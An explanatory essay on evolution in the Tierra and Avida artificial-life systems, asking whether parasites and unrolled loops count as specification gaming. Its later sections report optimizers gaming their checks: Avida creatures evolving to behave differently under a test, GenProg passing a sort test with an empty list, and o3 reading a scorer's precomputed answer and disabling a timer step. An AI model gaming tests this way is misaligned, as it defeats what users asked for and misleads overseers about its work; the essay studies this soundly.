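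A single flipped bit can produce a parasite in Tierra. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the template 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the third digit of the first template flips, the start of the routine has the same template as the end of the creature. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copying routine.

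When the offspring tries to call the missing routine, Tierra searches nearby memory for the matching template and may find it in a neighbour. The offspring then runs the neighbour's code to copy itself. Having only 45 instructions to copy gives it an advantage wherever the slicer favours small creatures. But these parasites can't replace their hosts completely, because when hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover.

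Parasites are also a more reproducible result than 72etq. Ray typically saw them within the first few million instructions of a run, whereas 72etq came from one run of fifteen billion instructions. They are easier to describe, too, because readers can follow the story without reading a copy loop. As early as 1992, the university magazine Messenger introduced Tierra's creatures as "cheaters, freeloaders, good neighbors". Ray thought such interactions mattered more than efficiency, and told Levy that "the bulk of evolution is coming from exploiting each other".

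The parasite story has also picked up errors. The 45-instruction creatures were the parasites, but in *The artificial life lesson*, an essay on a software company's blog, the ancestor's descendants shrink to 45 instructions before parasites appear.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) lists symbiosis alongside parasitism among the behaviours of Tierra's evolving programs. Ray described two creatures that could reproduce only when both were present, but he had made them by cutting up the ancestor by hand, and he did not know whether such pairs had ever evolved. The 2025 paper may instead be referring to Ray's "social" creatures, which evolved and need a similar neighbour to reproduce.

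### The unrolled loop behind Avida's doubled genomes

Lehman and colleagues describe one unrolled loop, from Avida, although they don't call it that. They include it because it resembles whole-genome duplication in nature. Reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction in Avida had noticed that some of its data fell into two clusters. The evolved creatures turned out to be either about as long as their 50-instruction ancestor or about twice as long.

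An Avida creature copies itself in a loop that ends when a test detects that it has just copied its last instruction. In the lineages that doubled, a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the test ran only after every two copies. This doubled loop works properly only for creatures of even length.

Suppose the creature has 51 instructions. The test runs after the 50th and 52nd copies, so it misses the last instruction, and the creature starts copying itself again from the beginning. The 102nd copy is the last instruction again, and this time the test detects it. The offspring then contains the whole program twice.

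Like 72etq's tripled loop, this loop can miss its exit if the creature has the wrong length, but in Avida missing the exit produced a working creature twice as long.

Lehman and colleagues treat the change in length as the surprise and do not report whether the second copy instruction also saved time. It probably did save some, because the creature checked half as often whether it had reached the end, but the doubled creature then had twice as much to copy. The language also matters, since one inserted instruction doubled Avida's loop, whereas the plain loop of 23awn, in Ray's repeated runs, needed two new instructions at once.

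### Tierra in AI safety writing

Lehman and colleagues connect their collection to AI safety through its examples of misspecified fitness functions, which they use to show how hard it is to predict what an incentive will produce. Tierra is not one of those examples, but the collection still brought it to safety readers. *The many ways AIs behave badly*, a forum post about the paper, lists ways in which existing agents "already (mis)behave", and the last item is Tierra's parasites and the parasites that preyed on them. The post treats as bad behaviour what Lehman and colleagues had presented as a similarity to nature.

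*Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, another forum post, picks out several favourite anecdotes from the collection, none of them about Tierra. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also cites the collection.

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains a catalogue of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A saved copy of the catalogue, *Specification Gaming Examples*, whose newest example dates from 2021, has no entry for Tierra, although fourteen of its entries cite Lehman and colleagues. Readers can submit cases, so Tierra may be missing only because nobody had proposed it.

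None of these safety sources mentions Tierra's unrolled loop. The one that does discuss Tierra cites it for parasites.

### Whether there was a specification to game

There is a good reason to leave Tierra out of such a catalogue. Specification gaming needs an objective, and Ray did not set one, so no result could count as wrong. *The artificial life lesson* contrasts Tierra's parasites, which arose in "a system with no specified goal", with the creatures that fell over instead of walking, whose goal was badly specified.

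The usual reply would be that the rules Ray chose still rewarded some creatures over others. Adami makes a similar point in a footnote, putting "natural" in quotation marks because the selection is "dictated by the user-specified environment". A designer can therefore reward something without having thought of it.

This reply is correct but limited when applied to the unrolled loop. Ray expected selection to favour faster copying, and only the method was unplanned. In Lehman and colleagues' scheme, the loop would belong with the solutions that exceeded expectations. It is a fair example of a real improvement that nobody requested, but it doesn't show an optimizer defeating its designer's wishes, because the result was consistent with what Ray wanted.

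Parasitism is an even odder choice as an example of misbehaviour, since Ray was hoping for something like it. He deliberately let creatures execute each other's code and wrote that freely evolving creatures would "discover means of mutual exploitation". Of the first run, he told Levy, "In my wildest dreams that was what I wanted." The parasites do show that programs sharing a computer can come to use one another's code in ways nobody wrote into them. This problem comes from the interaction between programs, so it can arise however well a designer has specified a goal.

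72etq's doubled size comes closest to specification gaming, because the measurement of size stopped serving the stated purpose of the time-slicing rule. Ray called time slices proportional to size "size neutral", but the slicer measured size by the memory block, and 72etq's code filled only half of its block.

Lehman and colleagues include a close parallel among their debugging examples. A simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, to save computation. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the long steps let them sink into the ground undetected. The simulator then pushed them back out, which gave them free energy to vibrate across the floor. In both systems, a number describing the creature's size determined how the computer treated it, and selection favoured creatures whose number gave them an advantage.

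Krakovna's catalogue also has a similar entry from a simulated ecosystem. Giving birth there used no energy, and one species came to live largely by producing young and eating them. The entry describes no task that the creatures failed. By that standard, 72etq's doubled size could be included too. It would be a mild case, because neutrality was a setting in Ray's run, not its purpose, and Ray admired the trick instead of fixing it.

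### Code optimizers with a stated goal

Ray later proposed giving Tierra a goal by inserting pieces of ordinary software into creatures and rewarding the creatures with processor time according to how well and how efficiently that software worked. The unrolled loop was part of his case because it showed that creatures could arrive at techniques programmers already used. According to Levy, IBM gave Ray a $15,000 prize because it was interested in applying his methods to parallel computers.

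This plan would have required someone to write a test of whether the inserted software worked, and a creature could have gained by passing the test without doing the job. Lehman and colleagues report similar cases from other researchers' attempts to evolve useful code. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutation and selection, had to fix a program that sorted numbers. The test checked that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, which limited processor use, it produced programs that slept forever.

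Something similar happened in Avida when Charles Ofria, one of its developers, tried to stop creatures from evolving faster replication. He had the system test each new mutant separately and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose. The creatures had evolved not to replicate when given the test's unchanging inputs, so the test no longer caught the fast ones. Krakovna's catalogue does include this case. Avida's creatures were much like Tierra's, but here they got round a rule that the experimenter had set for a definite purpose.

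AI systems that optimize code have since produced both real speedups and false ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the better versions are changed further. The system found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Google's Gemini models, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Like the unrolled loop, the new method did the same work in less time.

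The evaluation group METR found a false speedup when it asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program for graphics processors run faster. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program for the correct answer the scoring program had already computed, and returned that answer. The code also disabled a step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish. As a result, the measured time did not show how fast o3's program was.

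72etq's doubled size is a little like this, since it also changed a number that determined a reward. But 72etq still had to copy itself. Tierra didn't use a score as a proxy for replication, so a creature that only appeared to copy itself left no descendants.

These systems also generate changes very differently. Tierra's mutations were random, and the ancestor contained no unrolled loop. Language models learn from large amounts of human code, in which loop unrolling is a standard technique. A model can write a complete unrolled loop in one step, including the paired instructions that 23awn would have had to gain together. If it does, it may just be repeating what programmers already do. A Tierra creature must also copy every extra instruction each time it reproduces, whereas AlphaEvolve's programs don't copy themselves, so a longer loop doesn't give them more to copy.

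Of the two AI systems, AlphaEvolve is closer to evolution, because it keeps many versions of a program and builds on the ones that score well. o3 found its shortcut while working on a single task, without generations of selection among rival programs. When METR asked whether it had done what the user wanted, o3 answered no. By contrast, nothing in 72etq represented what Ray wanted, so Kelly's description of the creature as "lying about its size" is only a metaphor. o3's training is the nearest thing it had to selection, because it strengthened behaviour that earned high scores, but METR tested the finished model and did not trace the shortcut back to particular rewards.
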